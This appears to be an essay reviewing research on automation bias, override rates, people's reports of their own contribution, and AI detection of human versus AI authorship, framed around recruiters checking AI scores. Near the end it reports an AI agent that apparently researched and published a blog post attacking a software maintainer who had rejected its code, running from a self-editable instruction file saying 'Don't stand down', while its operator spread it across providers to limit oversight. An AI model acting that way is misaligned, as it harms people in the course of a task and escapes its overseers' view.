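The doctors gave the drug to 89% of the "highly sensitive" patients and 56% of the others. At those rates, about 19 of the 30 patients in the first group would recover and about 14 in the second, a difference due entirely to the doctors' choices. The doctors then rated the drug's effectiveness at 69.5 out of 100 for the first group and 51 for the second, when the correct answer for both was 50. In a second experiment the drug had no effect, and the doctors failed to realise this. Recruiters rarely get such feedback, so they have even less chance to learn.

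### A system that got steadily worse

*Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics* (Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues, 2026) tested how reviewers cope when a good system starts to fail. The 48 participants classified recorded heart sounds as normal or abnormal with help from an AI system. The paper calls all of them physicians, although 37.5% were final-year medical students. The instructions stated that the system had been 96% accurate in testing.

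Each participant heard 40 recordings in four blocks of ten. The researchers edited the recommendations so that 90% were right in the first block, 60% in the second, 50% in the third and none in the fourth. In the fourth block they also paired each sound with the visual display of a different recording, as a further sign that something was wrong.

Participants' accuracy with the AI's help fell from 81% in the first block to 58% in the last. In the first block, they would have done better by accepting every recommendation. In the last block, every recommendation was wrong, so participants answered correctly only when they overrode the system. They did so 58% of the time and followed it the other 42%.

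Half of the participants had to give their own answer before they saw the recommendation, and could then change it. This "cognitive forcing" technique is meant to make people think about a case before the advice can anchor them. The accuracy of these first answers did not decline significantly over the four blocks. In the last three blocks, the first answers were more accurate than participants' answers with the AI's help, so the advice must have led people to abandon correct answers. The first answers are a record of what the reviewer would have decided without the machine, which the recruiter's employer doesn't have.

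Answering first did not protect people from bad advice. In the last block, participants who answered first were right 52% of the time, compared with 65% for those who saw the recommendation first, the reverse of what the researchers had predicted. Schlicker and colleagues tentatively suggest that participants lost confidence in their own judgement faster than they lost trust in the system, perhaps because they had read that it was 96% accurate. This matters for companies that want to show that their recruiters decide independently. If recruiters record a judgement before seeing the score and can change it afterwards, the company can measure the score's influence but hasn't prevented it.

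Few participants realised that the system was failing. Afterwards, only six of the 48 mentioned unprompted that it had become less reliable, and 18 said so when the researchers asked directly about changes. Yet participants had rejected more than half of the recommendations in the last block. People can evidently disagree with individual recommendations without concluding that the system is failing, so an employer shouldn't count on its recruiters to report the problem.

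The trial always presented its blocks in the same order, and the last block combined two faults, so nobody can tell which fault produced its results. A real system would probably fail less completely and more slowly, which could make the failure harder to notice. But real doctors can examine the patient, while these participants had little more than a recording.

### Advice from language models

Language models write fluently and can explain their recommendations, which may make their wrong advice more persuasive. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, a randomised trial from the summer of 2025, gave 44 doctors in Pakistan six written cases to diagnose in 75 minutes. All had completed 20 hours of AI training that covered how to evaluate its output critically. They could choose whether to consult recommendations from GPT-4o, a model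 behind ChatGPT, and about 70% did, according to NEJM Clinician. For half the doctors, the researchers had inserted errors into the recommendations for three of the six cases.

Doctors who saw unaltered recommendations scored 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, and those who saw the flawed ones scored 73.3%. Doctors' preferred diagnoses were correct in 90.5% of cases in the first group and 76.1% in the second. If the errors lowered scores only in the three cases that contained them, the drop in those cases was about twice the average drop. GPT-4o is an old model by now, but the researchers chose the errors, so the trial measures how doctors respond to bad advice rather than how often a current model would give it.

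Both groups had access to AI, so the trial doesn't show how well the doctors would have done without it. *Diagnostic reasoning with and without AI* compared the diagnoses of 185 medical students before and after they used AI. Accuracy rose overall, with 65 students improving and 26 getting worse. An employer could therefore see better decisions on average after introducing a tool, even if using it led some recruiters to abandon good ones.

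For their hiring experiment, Wilson and colleagues measured how often three real language models favoured White candidates when screening résumés, and copied those rates in some of the simulated recommendations. In those rounds, the simulated system favoured White candidates for high-status jobs about 74% of the time, and participants did so 75% of the time. The peak of 90% came from rounds in which the recommendations for these jobs favoured one group exclusively, so participants departed from the recommendations only slightly. Even participants who considered the recommendations poor changed their choices substantially after seeing them.

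These participants may not have made a mistake in any single round. Four of the five candidates had relevant experience and were about equally qualified by design, so the recommended ones were always a reasonable choice. Someone with no strong preference could sensibly have used the recommendation to break a tie. The harm appears only over many rounds, when the same group keeps winning the ties.

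### When people overrule the machine

The size of the effect varies a lot and, according to *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), appears to depend on the task, the interface and accountability. The choice of participants matters too. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found nine studies with evidence of automation bias and four without. Many of the nine used online workers on tasks in which they had no stake or expertise, such as judging whether a criminal would reoffend. Studies of experts doing realistic work found much weaker evidence or none.

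People who get paid per task have good reason to accept a recommendation and move on, so these experiments may overstate how much professionals defer. *What is Human in Judgment* (2026) also found that participants from the US Military Academy at West Point were significantly less likely than the general public to follow incorrect AI advice on an easy identification task. But wrong advice clearly affected the radiologists and the doctors in Pakistan, who were professionals.

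Alon-Barkat and Busuioc ran three experiments in the Netherlands and found no general deference to algorithms. Participants acted as members of a school board who had to dismiss one of three new teachers. For each teacher, they saw a short written assessment from a personnel officer and a score out of 10 that predicted future performance. They were told the score was 95% accurate. The teacher with the lowest score never had the worst written assessment, so participants had to decide which source to trust. Half were told that an algorithm had produced the scores, and the other half that consultants had.

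Few participants followed the scores, whoever or whatever had produced them:

| Participants | Dismissed the lowest-scoring teacher, algorithm's score | Dismissed the lowest-scoring teacher, consultants' score |
|---|---|---|
| 1,509 members of the public (first two experiments) | 11.1% | 10.5% |
| 1,345 civil servants (third experiment) | 4.8% | 8.6% |

The second experiment suggested that people defer selectively. Participants of Dutch descent followed the low score 12.3% of the time when the teacher had a Moroccan surname and 8.6% when she had a Dutch one, and this pattern was no stronger for the algorithm than for the consultants. The evidence is fairly weak because the difference was statistically significant only in a one-sided test, which looks for an effect in the predicted direction. The civil servants showed the reverse pattern, following the low score 5.0% of the time for the Moroccan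 surname and 8.3% for the Dutch one. They took part in February 2021, just after the Dutch government had resigned over a scandal in which tax officials using a risk-scoring algorithm had wrongly accused many families of foreign descent of benefits fraud. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc think the scandal had made the civil servants more alert to discrimination.

These results conflict less with the heart-sound trial than they seem to, because the participants had only three teachers to consider and the evidence against each score was right next to it. The results show that people will overrule a score when they can see a good reason to, but not that they would look for one after reading 900 applications. The comparison with human advice may also depend on the setting. In *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making*, an experiment with 86 intensive-care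 doctors, AI suggestions significantly changed the doses they prescribed, but information about other doctors' prescriptions did not.

The best evidence that reviewers override recommendations independently comes from a child-protection hotline. In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, call workers decide which reports of abuse or neglect to investigate, and since August 2016 they have had a computer-generated risk score from 1 to 20. The county later found that a technical fault had made some scores wrong. De-Arteaga and colleagues compared the scores the workers saw with the ones they should have seen. Workers were less likely to follow a recommendation when the score was wrong, even when the software had marked the report for mandatory investigation and they needed a supervisor's approval to reject it.

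These workers had information that did not come from the model, because they heard the call and could look up the family's records. A participant in the heart-sound trial had only one short recording to compare with the recommendation. The errors were often small, and a score counted as "wrong" if it differed from what the model should have calculated, whether or not it differed from the child's actual risk. Still, the workers tended to override wrong scores more often than correct ones, which they could not have done by disagreeing at random.

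People also reject good advice. Algorithm aversion is the tendency to ignore an algorithm's recommendations after seeing that it can make mistakes. De-Arteaga and colleagues review experiments in which people preferred human judgement even when the evidence clearly showed the algorithm was more accurate. They note that research on automation bias has mostly concerned diagnosis, where a correct answer already exists, while research on aversion has mostly concerned predictions. Hiring involves both, because a recruiter checks whether a candidate has the required experience and also predicts how well they will do the job.

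In *A randomized crossover study of cardiologist reporting of severe aortic stenosis*, five cardiologists read 200 heart scans, half of which showed a severely narrowed valve. The AI system gave every severe case a high probability. The cardiologists' misdiagnosis rate was 20.6% without the AI's results and only slightly lower with them. Most of the errors involved a less obvious form of the disease and persisted even though the AI had indicated the right diagnosis. The cardiologists influenced the results, but deferring to the AI more often would have helped their patients.

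### Review times and override rates at work

In March 2023 the news organisation ProPublica reported that doctors at Cigna, a US health insurer, had refused more than 300,000 claims over two months in 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. Software first flagged claims in which the treatment did not match the diagnosis, and doctors then signed the refusals in batches. Cigna replied that the software was a simple sorting tool that did not use AI, and that patients had already received the treatment. Nobody can read a medical file in 1.2 seconds, so a statement that a doctor had examined each patient's records would have been false. The average time doesn't show how many refusals were wrong.

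Patients sued Cigna in July 2023, and in March 2025 a federal judge in California allowed part of the case to continue. A California law in force since January 2025 prohibits health insurers from letting AI alone decide whether care is medically necessary.

Polish job centres began using a computer-scored interview in 2014 to sort unemployed people into three profiles, which determined the help they could get. Clerks could change a profile but did so in fewer than 1 in 100 cases. Accounts of the system mention clerks who lacked time and feared trouble with their superiors. The override rate may have understated the clerks' influence, because a clerk who disliked the likely result could have changed how they asked the questions or entered the answers. The Panoptykon Foundation, a Polish digital-rights group, criticised the system. The Constitutional Tribunal ruled against its legal basis in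 2018, and the government abandoned it in 2019.

Spanish police use a system called VioGén to estimate the risk that a victim of domestic violence will suffer another attack. The Eticas Foundation, which audits algorithms, reported in 2022 that officers kept the system's risk level in about 95% of cases. They could raise the level but not lower it, so any officer who thought it was too high had to keep it and was counted as agreeing. Spain introduced a revised version, VioGén 2, in 2025.

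Coding agents, AI systems that write and run software, often ask for permission before they run a command or change a file. Anthropic reported in March 2026 that users of its agent, Claude Code, approved 93% of these requests. The company responded by adding a mode in which another AI model decides many of them instead of the user. Most of the requests were probably harmless, so approving them was probably correct.

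In February 2026, Anthropic found that experienced users of Claude Code let it act without asking more often than new users did, but also interrupted it more often (in about 9% of turns, compared with 5%). Some experienced users may have switched from checking each step in advance to watching the work as a whole. A count of approved requests would not measure this kind of oversight.

### What a low override rate can show

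An override rate depends on the system as well as the reviewer. Suppose a system is wrong about a share e of files, and the reviewer catches a share d of those errors and wrongly overturns a share f of the correct recommendations. The override rate is then

e × d + (1 − e) × f

Two very different reviewers can have the same rate. Both of the recruiters in this invented example review 1,000 files and never overturn a correct recommendation:

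| | Careful recruiter, good system | Careless recruiter, poor system |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong recommendations | 20 | 200 |
| Share the recruiter catches | 90% | 9% |
| Override rate | 1.8% | 1.8% |
| Wrong results that remain | 2 | 182 |

Reviewers may make few changes to an AI's work because the work is good. In *Blinded, randomized trial of sonographer versus AI cardiac function assessment*, cardiologists reviewed initial assessments of heart scans, some made by AI and others by sonographers, the specialists who carry out the scans. They substantially changed the AI's assessments less often and took less time to review them. The cardiologists did not know which assessments came from AI, so deference to AI is unlikely to explain the difference. The researchers concluded that the AI's initial assessments were at least as good as the sonographers' and possibly better, which would explain why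 they needed fewer changes.

Short review times can mislead for the same reason. *AI-interpreted echocardiograms comparable to human reports, may halve reading time* (Buzby, 2026) describes another trial, in which cardiologists could not tell AI drafts from human ones. Checking a good draft may take less time than writing a report from scratch. The 1.2 seconds at Cigna is different because it is too short for any reading.

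The absence of any overrides is more informative, if there are enough files. Suppose a system is wrong about 1% of files and a competent recruiter would catch half of its errors. The chance that this recruiter finds nothing to change in 100 files is 0.995¹⁰⁰, or about 61%, so an override rate of zero is unremarkable. Over 1,000 files, the chance drops to 0.7%. If there are still no overrides, either the recruiter isn't really checking, the system makes fewer errors than assumed, or the files don't contain the information needed to catch them.

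A low override rate is therefore only weak evidence of rubber-stamping until someone adds other facts. These would make the inference much stronger:

- People who assessed a sample of the same files without seeing the recommendations found many errors.
- The files contained enough information for a competent reviewer to spot those errors.
- The reviewers did not open the files, or closed them too soon to have read them.
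- Overriding required extra work or a supervisor's approval, while confirming took one click.
- The override rate stayed the same when the system got worse.

The last of these is especially useful because it compares the reviewer's behaviour under different conditions. In Allegheny County, the evidence of independent judgement was that workers responded differently to wrong and correct scores, whatever their overall override rate. An employer can make a similar comparison by planting errors in some of the files.

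A high override rate doesn't prove much by itself either, because reviewers may be rejecting good recommendations, as some participants did in the first block of the heart-sound trial.

### Green's case against oversight rules

Laws that require a person to check an algorithm assume that people can do it. Green (2021), in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, examined 41 laws, bills and other policy documents and concluded that this assumption was mostly false. According to Green, the vast majority of research suggests that people cannot reliably perform the oversight these policies require.

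Green also argues that ineffective oversight can be worse than none. If a rule allows a government to use a flawed algorithm as long as a person makes the final decision, the algorithm looks acceptable without being fixed. The rule also lets the agency and the software's supplier shift the blame for errors to a front-line worker. The Dutch benefits scandal fits this description quite well. Tax officials checked the applications that the algorithm flagged, but the country's data protection authority found that both the automated selection and the officials' investigations were discriminatory.

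The earlier Allegheny study supports a more favourable view of human reviewers than Green's article does. De-Arteaga and colleagues concluded that their results highlighted the risks of full automation, since a fully automated hotline would have acted on every wrong score. However, the hotline workers had good independent information and the authority to use it. The study shows that oversight can work under those conditions, which is compatible with Green's complaint that most policies rely on oversight without any check that it works.

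Brookings' *AI's threat to individual autonomy in hiring decisions* argues that rules calling for a human in the loop do not adequately address the problem the researchers found. But their original paper opposes removing people from hiring decisions, because people bring flexibility, accountability and moral judgement.

Green would also keep people involved. Green proposes that an agency should have to justify in writing why an algorithm suits a particular decision and give evidence that the planned human oversight works. The agency could use the algorithm only after the public had reviewed the justification and it had been approved. This review could become a formality too, but it would happen once per system rather than once per file, so reviewers would have more time than a recruiter with 1,000 applications.

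An agency would also have to decide what "works" means. Schlicker and colleagues suggest two possible standards: the person and the machine together do better than the machine alone, or they do no worse than the person alone. In the last block of the heart-sound trial, the system was always wrong and participants were right 58% of the time, so they easily met the first standard. They failed the second because they would have done better without the system. A hospital could therefore describe the same doctors as an effective safeguard or as victims of automation bias, depending on which standard it chose.

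## Whether people can report their own share

Asking a recruiter is a useful check on an AI system's report about them only if the recruiter's own account is more accurate. People usually know what they did, at least soon afterwards, but they are much worse at knowing what influenced their judgement. They may also have reasons to withhold what they do know.

### Inferring causes instead of observing them

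Nisbett and Wilson (1977), in *Telling More Than We Can Know*, argued that people often cannot observe what caused their judgements. When asked why they chose something, they infer a plausible cause from general beliefs about why people choose such things. Their answer tends to be right if the real cause was noticeable and plausible, and wrong if it wasn't.

In one experiment, 52 passers-by examined four identical pairs of nylon stockings and picked the pair they thought was the best quality. They preferred the right-most pair to the left-most by almost four to one, but nobody gave its position as a reason. When the researchers asked directly whether position had mattered, nearly everyone denied it.

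Recruiters may also misreport how much a score influenced them, even though a score is a more plausible influence than a place on a table. In another study that Nisbett and Wilson describe, students estimated how people had behaved on average in three experiments, and some of them first learned how one participant had behaved. This information affected some estimates strongly and others not at all, but those students reported relying on it moderately every time. A recruiter may likewise say "I took the score into account" about every file, however much the score affected each decision.

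If people infer their reasons, an outsider should be able to give much the same account. Nisbett and Wilson found this when students read an extract from a novel, with or without certain passages. The passages had no detectable effect on the extract's emotional impact. Most students who had read the passages thought they had increased the impact, and students who had not read them predicted almost the same effect.

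This complicates any comparison between a recruiter's account and an AI system's. Suppose both report that a gap in the candidate's employment history was decisive. They may agree only because the AI system has learned the same beliefs about recruiters that the recruiter holds, from human writing.

Nisbett and Wilson acknowledged that they had largely chosen situations where they expected people to be wrong, so their results can't show how often people are wrong in general. Critics added that they never defined the mental processes that people supposedly couldn't report, and that some of the supporting studies used inappropriate statistical tests. A reanalysis of one related study found clear evidence that participants had access to their reasons. It is probably more useful to ask when people have such access than whether they do.

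### Defending a choice they did not make

In the first experiment on "choice blindness", participants saw pairs of photographs of women and chose the more attractive face. The researchers then handed them the chosen photograph and asked why they had picked it. In three of 15 trials, the researchers used a card trick to hand over the rejected photograph instead. According to *Self-Relevance Does Not Moderate Choice Blindness in Adolescents and Children*, participants missed 87% of the swaps at the time, and 70% remained undetected after the experiment. Some participants justified their choice with features that only the rejected face had.

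*Sad Facial Expressions Increase Choice Blindness* describes comparisons that found no significant difference between people's explanations of real and swapped choices in how certain, specific, emotional or complex they were. A company that asks a recruiter to explain a month-old rejection should therefore not treat a fluent, detailed answer as proof that the recruiter had those reasons at the time.

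Choosing between two strangers' faces matters much less than choosing whom to interview, but *Memory impairment is not sufficient for choice blindness to occur* notes that researchers have also found the effect in moral decisions and consumer preferences. A stronger objection is that people may notice a swap without reporting it. *Restoring sight in choice blindness* found signs in participants' pupils and behaviour that they had detected some of the swaps they didn't report. If so, part of the effect may come from what people are willing or able to say.

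### "I would have decided the same anyway"

A recruiter might say, "I would have rejected this candidate without the score." Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl (2023) tested claims of this kind in *ChatGPT's inconsistent moral advice influences users' judgment*. Participants read advice from an early version of ChatGPT that argued for or against sacrificing one person to save five from a runaway trolley, then judged whether the sacrifice was right. The researchers analysed the answers of 767 people who could afterwards identify both the advice and its source.

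The advice clearly changed people's judgements, but 80% said they would have judged the same way without it. Any one of them could have been right, but the researchers had assigned the advice at random, so both groups should have given similar answers about what they would have thought without it. Those answers instead leaned towards whichever advice people had read. Participants also estimated that only 67% of others would have reached the same judgement without the advice.

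People may also credit the wrong source. In *First Impressions* (Wang, Goyal and colleagues, 2026), 278 people rated four products after reading the description, and again after seeing each of two additions, an AI summary of customer reviews and some actual reviews. About two thirds of the time, people ranked the source that had changed their ratings more as the more helpful one. In about 28% of cases they ranked the reviews as more helpful although the AI summary had changed their ratings more, and the reverse happened in only about 5%. This analysis was exploratory. A source can also influence people who don't find it helpful, so a mismatch doesn't always mean that they misjudged its influence.

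People have some awareness of AI's influence. In *Annie, Are You Okay?* (2026), people whose judgements shifted more after personalised AI advice also reported feeling more influenced. A recruiter may well notice that a score was persuasive, but would find it much harder to know what would have happened without it.

### Remembering whose idea it was

People should find it easier to report who thought of something, because that is a question about an event. In *The AI Memory Gap*, Zindulka, Goller and colleagues (2025) tested how well people remember this. They asked 184 people to come up with five short ideas for each of eight problems, such as plastic waste in the oceans, and then to write a sentence about each idea. Participants used a chatbot for half the ideas and half the sentences. About a week later, they saw their 40 sentences mixed with 20 unfamiliar ones. For each sentence they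 recognised, they said whether they had produced the idea and the wording alone or with AI.

These are the researchers' estimates of how often people were right:

| Source of the idea | Source of the sentence | Right about the idea | Right about the sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person | Person | 92.4% | 91.5% |
| Person | AI | 64.0% | 80.0% |
| AI | Person | 37.7% | 79.0% |
| AI | AI | 79.3% | 89.2% |

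The 37.7% is worse than guessing. When people had put an AI's idea into their own words, they usually remembered the idea as theirs. The test may have encouraged this mistake, because it showed them the sentence but not the original idea. Of the participants, 58% said they had used clues such as writing style, which would make an AI's idea look like their own if they had written the sentence.

When the AI had supplied the idea and people had written the sentence, they were slightly less likely to be right the more confident they felt. They still rated their confidence at about 80 out of 100, compared with 85 when they had done both. A recruiter who rewrites a model's interview questions could therefore sincerely and confidently claim to have thought of them.

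Participants did not know they would take a memory test, and they had little reason to care about the ideas. People may remember important work better. But the experiment also kept the human and AI steps separate, and real writing often mixes them. *Artificial Intelligence Use in Medical Writing*, an opinion article by a medical author who typically revises a manuscript about 20 times, describes how hard it can become to recognise one's own wording after many rounds of AI editing. If the trip planners in Kim and colleagues' CoTrace study were right to lower their ratings after seeing the analysis, people can also misjudge their part without a week's delay.

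### Feeling like the author and claiming to be one

People can know that an AI system wrote a text and still not credit it. *The AI Ghostwriter Effect* (Draxler, Werner and colleagues, 2023) reports two studies, with 30 and 96 participants, on personal texts such as postcards written with GPT-3, an early language model. Participants tended not to consider themselves the owners or authors of the AI's text, but they often did not credit the AI publicly. The researchers call this the AI ghostwriter effect.

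The mismatch between whom people considered the owner of a text and whom they named as its author was even larger when they believed the ghostwriter was human than when they believed it was an AI. Many people would sign a postcard with their own name no matter who drafted it, so leaving out the ghostwriter isn't necessarily an attempt to deceive. But a reader who took the signature as a report of who wrote the text would still be misled.

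A sincere feeling of ownership is also a poor guide to how much someone contributed. Wei, Subbiah and colleagues (2026), in *Ownership in AI-Assisted Everyday Tasks*, asked people to describe one AI-assisted task that felt like their own work and one that didn't. Only 42% said they could definitely have done the task that felt like their own without AI, compared with 63% for the other task. Some had used AI to illustrate children's books they could not have drawn themselves, and felt proud because the vision was theirs. The survey had only 64 usable responses, mostly from heavy AI users in the researchers' own networks, so the percentages may not hold elsewhere.

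One respondent said of reviewing an AI's work, "I was in the loop, but I wasn't in charge". This description is more informative than most of the sample sentences in Colorado's draft rules.

### Undeclared AI use

The gap between actual and declared AI use is large in academic publishing. He and Bu (2025), in *Academic Journals' AI Policies Fail to Curb the Surge*, examined 75,172 papers published since 2023 and found that only 76 disclosed using AI for writing. By their estimate, papers with statistical signs of AI use outnumbered papers that disclosed it by roughly 40 to 1 in early 2025. Their method can't distinguish an author who had AI polish the grammar from one who had it write whole passages. Many publishers don't require disclosure for light copy-editing, so some of the papers that didn't disclose AI use may have followed the rules.

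Requiring authors to disclose AI use doesn't guarantee that they will. The American Association for Cancer Research requires it, but fewer than 25% of authors complied, according to a *Nature* report quoted in *AI Tool Detects LLM-Generated Text in Research Papers and Peer Reviews* (Price, 2025). The association's own analysis, *Quantifying and Assessing the Use of Generative AI by Authors and Reviewers* (Evanko and Di Natale), found that an AI-text detector flagged 23% of abstracts submitted in 2024 but only 0.22% of those submitted before ChatGPT's release, so false alarms are unlikely to explain much of the increase.

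More disclosure doesn't necessarily mean better information. *Expectations and Practices around AI Disclosure in CS Research* found AI statements in 64% of submissions to ICLR 2026, a machine learning conference. But authors most often disclosed polishing text and editing code, which researchers considered less important to disclose than help with designing the research.

Reviewers also break the rules. ICML, another machine learning conference, prohibited some of its 2026 reviewers from using language models at all. *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review* (Kim, Deng and colleagues, 2026) reports an anonymous survey in which 22.5% of the reviewers under this rule admitted using one. A detector classified only 52.2% of the reviews written under the rule as human-written, which suggests the true figure was higher. But the two percentages aren't directly comparable, because many reviewers didn't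 answer the survey and detectors make mistakes. The same paper cites a workplace study of 48,340 people in which over half reported concealing AI use and presenting its output as their own.

Researchers have tried to get round the problem with students by asking indirectly. In *Underreporting of AI use*, Ling, Kale and Imas (2026) asked 338 university students about their own AI use and their peers'. Reported use was about 30 percentage points higher for peers, but KQED, a US broadcaster, points out that students may have been overestimating their peers' use as well as hiding their own.

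*Unmasking academic cheating behavior in the artificial intelligence era* (Nguyen and Goto, 2024) avoided this ambiguity with a list experiment among Vietnamese undergraduates. In a list experiment, people say how many statements on a list apply to them, but not which ones. One group's list has an extra statement about the sensitive behaviour, and the difference between the groups' average counts shows how common that behaviour is. The rate of AI-assisted cheating measured this way was almost three times the rate measured by direct questions.

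### Honest mistakes and motives

Poor memory can't explain this threefold difference, because it should affect both kinds of question. *Estimating the prevalence of LLM-assisted text in scholarly writing* (2025) reports that researchers in a 2025 Springer Nature survey said they had not disclosed around half of their language model use. Poor memory can't explain that either, since they remembered the use when surveyed. Participants in Zindulka and colleagues' experiment, by contrast, had no obvious reason to lie. Anonymity may reduce concealment, but it won't correct sincere memory errors.

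Authors and students usually have an incentive to overstate their own part. *Disclosure Bias in AI Reviewers* (2026) cites research showing that people have less trust in those who disclose AI use and see known AI users as less competent. The incentive can reverse in a company that wants its staff to use AI. In Chicago Booth Review's *Why Students Lie About Using AI*, the interviewer suggests that employees might exaggerate their AI use, and Imas agrees that the context matters.

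An official who has to answer for a harmful decision has good reason to understate their own part, because "the system flagged the family" attracts less blame than "I decided to investigate them". It is plausible that officials do this, but the gaps measured above come from authors, reviewers, employees and students, who weren't in that position. The same recruiter could have reason both to overstate and to understate their part. The safe answer is "I read every one" when a manager asks whether they check the files, but it may be "I followed the score" when a lawyer asks about a discriminatory rejection.

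Incentives can also change the decision itself. In *AI Recommendations and Non-instrumental Image Concerns* (2025), participants could replace their own answer with an AI recommendation that they knew was 85% accurate. Participants given a reason to worry about their image followed the recommendation 4.5 percentage points less often, although the answers they kept were right only about a quarter of the time. A recruiter who wants to look independent could reject a few good recommendations for the same reason.

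### What the recruiter can still tell us

People can report what they saw more accurately than how it affected them. In another of Nisbett and Wilson's experiments, 81 students memorised word pairs such as "ocean–moon" and later answered questions such as one asking them to name a detergent. Memorising the pairs raised the frequency of related answers, such as the brand Tide, from 10% to 20%. Nearly all the students could remember nearly all the pairs, but they almost never mentioned one as a reason for their answer. So a recruiter who says "I saw the score before I read the letter" deserves more trust than one who says "the score didn't affect me".

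The recruiter may also have used information that never reached the software, such as a phone call with a former manager or a memory of meeting the candidate at a job fair. An AI system that had only the application would miss this. If the recruiter reports such a call, the company can often check by asking the former manager.

Recruiters can also list the reasons they considered, even if they can't tell which was decisive. If a recruiter says a candidate lacked retail experience and the application shows four years of it, the company has found a mistake, whatever caused the rejection. Notes made at the time are more useful than explanations given after a complaint, when the recruiter knows the outcome and may have something to defend.

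Reviewers' doubts are especially likely to go unrecorded. A recruiter might suspect that a score is wrong but confirm it because an override needs a supervisor's approval, and the log would then show only agreement. Companies should ask about such doubts specifically, because reviewers may not volunteer them, as in Schlicker and colleagues' heart-sound trial.

The recruiter's account can therefore be used to correct an AI system's report about what the recruiter read, whom they called or what worried them, but it is a poor test of whether the recruiter changed the result. To estimate the recruiter's effect, the company could hide the scores for a random sample of applications and compare the recruiter's decisions on those with their decisions on the rest.

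## What an AI system can observe of the human's part

A recruiter may misremember a month-old rejection, but the recruiter was at least there. The AI system had finished scoring the application before the recruiter opened the file. This is the basis of a simple argument, the argument from access, against relying on the system to report what the human did:

1. A report is reliable only about what the reporter observed or was reliably told.
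2. Much of the human's part lies outside the model's context window.
3. The system therefore cannot vouch for the human's part.

For a language model, observing something is nearly the same as being told about it, because almost everything arrives as text in the context window. A line saying that a recruiter opened a file may have been recorded by the company's software or typed by someone who hadn't checked, and the two can look identical to the model.

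### What a text reveals about its writer

People often report reliably on things they neither saw nor heard about, so the argument's premise is too strict. A doctor can tell from an X-ray that a patient once broke an arm, and language models can now do something similar with text. In *Frontier models need only one text*, Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026) gave models one document at a time, with no internet access and no other writing for comparison. They asked whether a person or an AI model had written the prose, and whether a person or an AI model had come up with the ideas. On a sample of 860 documents, Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 94% accuracy on the prose and 97% on the ideas.

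In Zindulka and colleagues' memory experiment, the combination people found hardest was an AI's idea in a person's own words. Fable 5.2 correctly identified where the ideas came from in 98% of such texts, though the two tasks are too different to compare directly. Two other recent models did worse on the same texts, with Claude Opus 5.5 right about the ideas 64% of the time and Gemini 4 Argon 30%.

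Fable 5.2 was weakest at recognising AI prose when the ideas came from a person, at 81% accuracy. Some of these documents contained very little AI prose, since the lightest edits in one dataset changed a median of 2% of the words. Misleading clues can also cause errors. Opus 5.5's answers sometimes cited a date as evidence that the text was older than language models. When they did, its accuracy at recognising AI prose with human ideas fell from 80% to 35%.

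An AI system that reads a finished job advert might correctly report that a person supplied the ideas and a model wrote the text, even without a record of the writing process. Any other capable model could do the same, so the system that helped write the advert has no special authority on this question. This method works only if the person's contribution left traces in the text. A recruiter's click to reject a candidate looks the same whether or not they read the file, and an advert that they checked but didn't change is identical to one that nobody checked.

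The premise should therefore also allow for reliable inference. Whether the argument still works depends on how much evidence of the human's part reaches the model, and that amount varies a lot between the stages of the process.

### Choices made before the model runs

The model may never receive the rejection threshold of 50 that the manager chose. If separate software compares each score with the threshold, the model's context window contains only the application and the scoring instructions. If the instructions mention the threshold, the model can quote it, but it can't determine that the manager considered 40 first. It also can't determine whether the manager, an engineer at the supplier or another language model wrote the instructions.

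An agent may even have written part of its own standing instructions. In February 2026, an AI agent called MJ Rathbun proposed a minor speed improvement to Matplotlib, a widely used Python library for drawing charts. Scott Shambaugh, who helps maintain the library, rejected the change. As Willison (2026) recounts in *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, the agent responded with a link to a blog post that accused Shambaugh of prejudice.

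According to Shambaugh, the agent probably researched, wrote and published the attack without anyone telling it to. The agent's operator came forward anonymously in mid-February and broadly agreed. In a statement included in the AI Incident Database's copy of Shambaugh's *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* (2026), the operator describes a "social experiment" in which the agent was to find and fix bugs in scientific software while the operator mostly sent replies of five to ten words. The operator denied ordering the attack or reading it before publication. One part of the statement reads "I did tell it what to say", but most likely a "not" is missing.

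Shambaugh put the odds at 75% that the agent had acted without instruction or approval, 20% that the operator had directed or approved the attack, and 5% that a person had only pretended to be an AI. The best evidence for autonomy was the agent's speed. The code change, the attack and a later apology all came within one continuous 59-hour stretch of activity, and the long posts appeared too quickly for a person to have researched and written them by hand. But the operator could have sent the agent messages during those hours, and Shambaugh had logs only of its actions on GitHub, the site where it submitted its code. The operator had also switched between models from several companies so that no single company could see everything the agent was doing. A reader commenting on Schneier's *Malicious AI* (2026) objected that nobody could call the agent autonomous without seeing the prompt.

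The agent commented on GitHub that its operator had given corrective guidance only after the incident. This fits the operator's statement, but the agreement is weak evidence because the operator controlled the agent and could have told it what to write.

An honest agent with no such instructions would still have had trouble answering. According to its instruction file, the agent started each session fresh and its files were its memory, so it would have lost any order from an earlier session that hadn't been saved. The file also included the line "Don't stand down" and called the agent a "scientific programming God", which may help explain the attack. But the file also invited the agent to edit it. Shambaugh thought that some lines sounded human and others read like AI writing, and the operator did not know when "Don't stand down" had been added or changed. The agent could read every instruction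 but could not tell which ones a person had written. A post on its blog described the file with the words "I wrote this. Or maybe it was written for me," which was about as accurate as the agent could be given what it had access to.

### Ideas absorbed in training

Human work can also influence a model without entering its context window. During training, a developer adjusts the model's internal numbers, called weights, to fit an enormous amount of text. The weights don't record which document contributed to which ability. A model that scores covering letters has probably learned what a strong one looks like from thousands of people's writing, but it can't name the people who influenced a particular score.

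This kind of influence is central to a dispute over the Navier–Stokes problem, the question of whether the equations of fluid flow can break down by producing infinite speeds. OpenAI published a solution on 8 September 2026. According to OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026), about 10,000 AI agents found it roughly 88 hours after the effort began.

Tristan Buckmaster, a mathematician at New York University, had been working on related problems for almost a year with Levent Alpöge, who works for OpenAI's competitor Anthropic. According to Scientific American, they had put all their drafts into OpenAI's coding tool, Codex, and thought these sessions were private. In a statement quoted in *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (Willison, 2026), Buckmaster says he asked OpenAI whether its model had been trained on the sessions or had access to them, and was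 told that the model did not look up user data. He says he asked again about training and got no answer.

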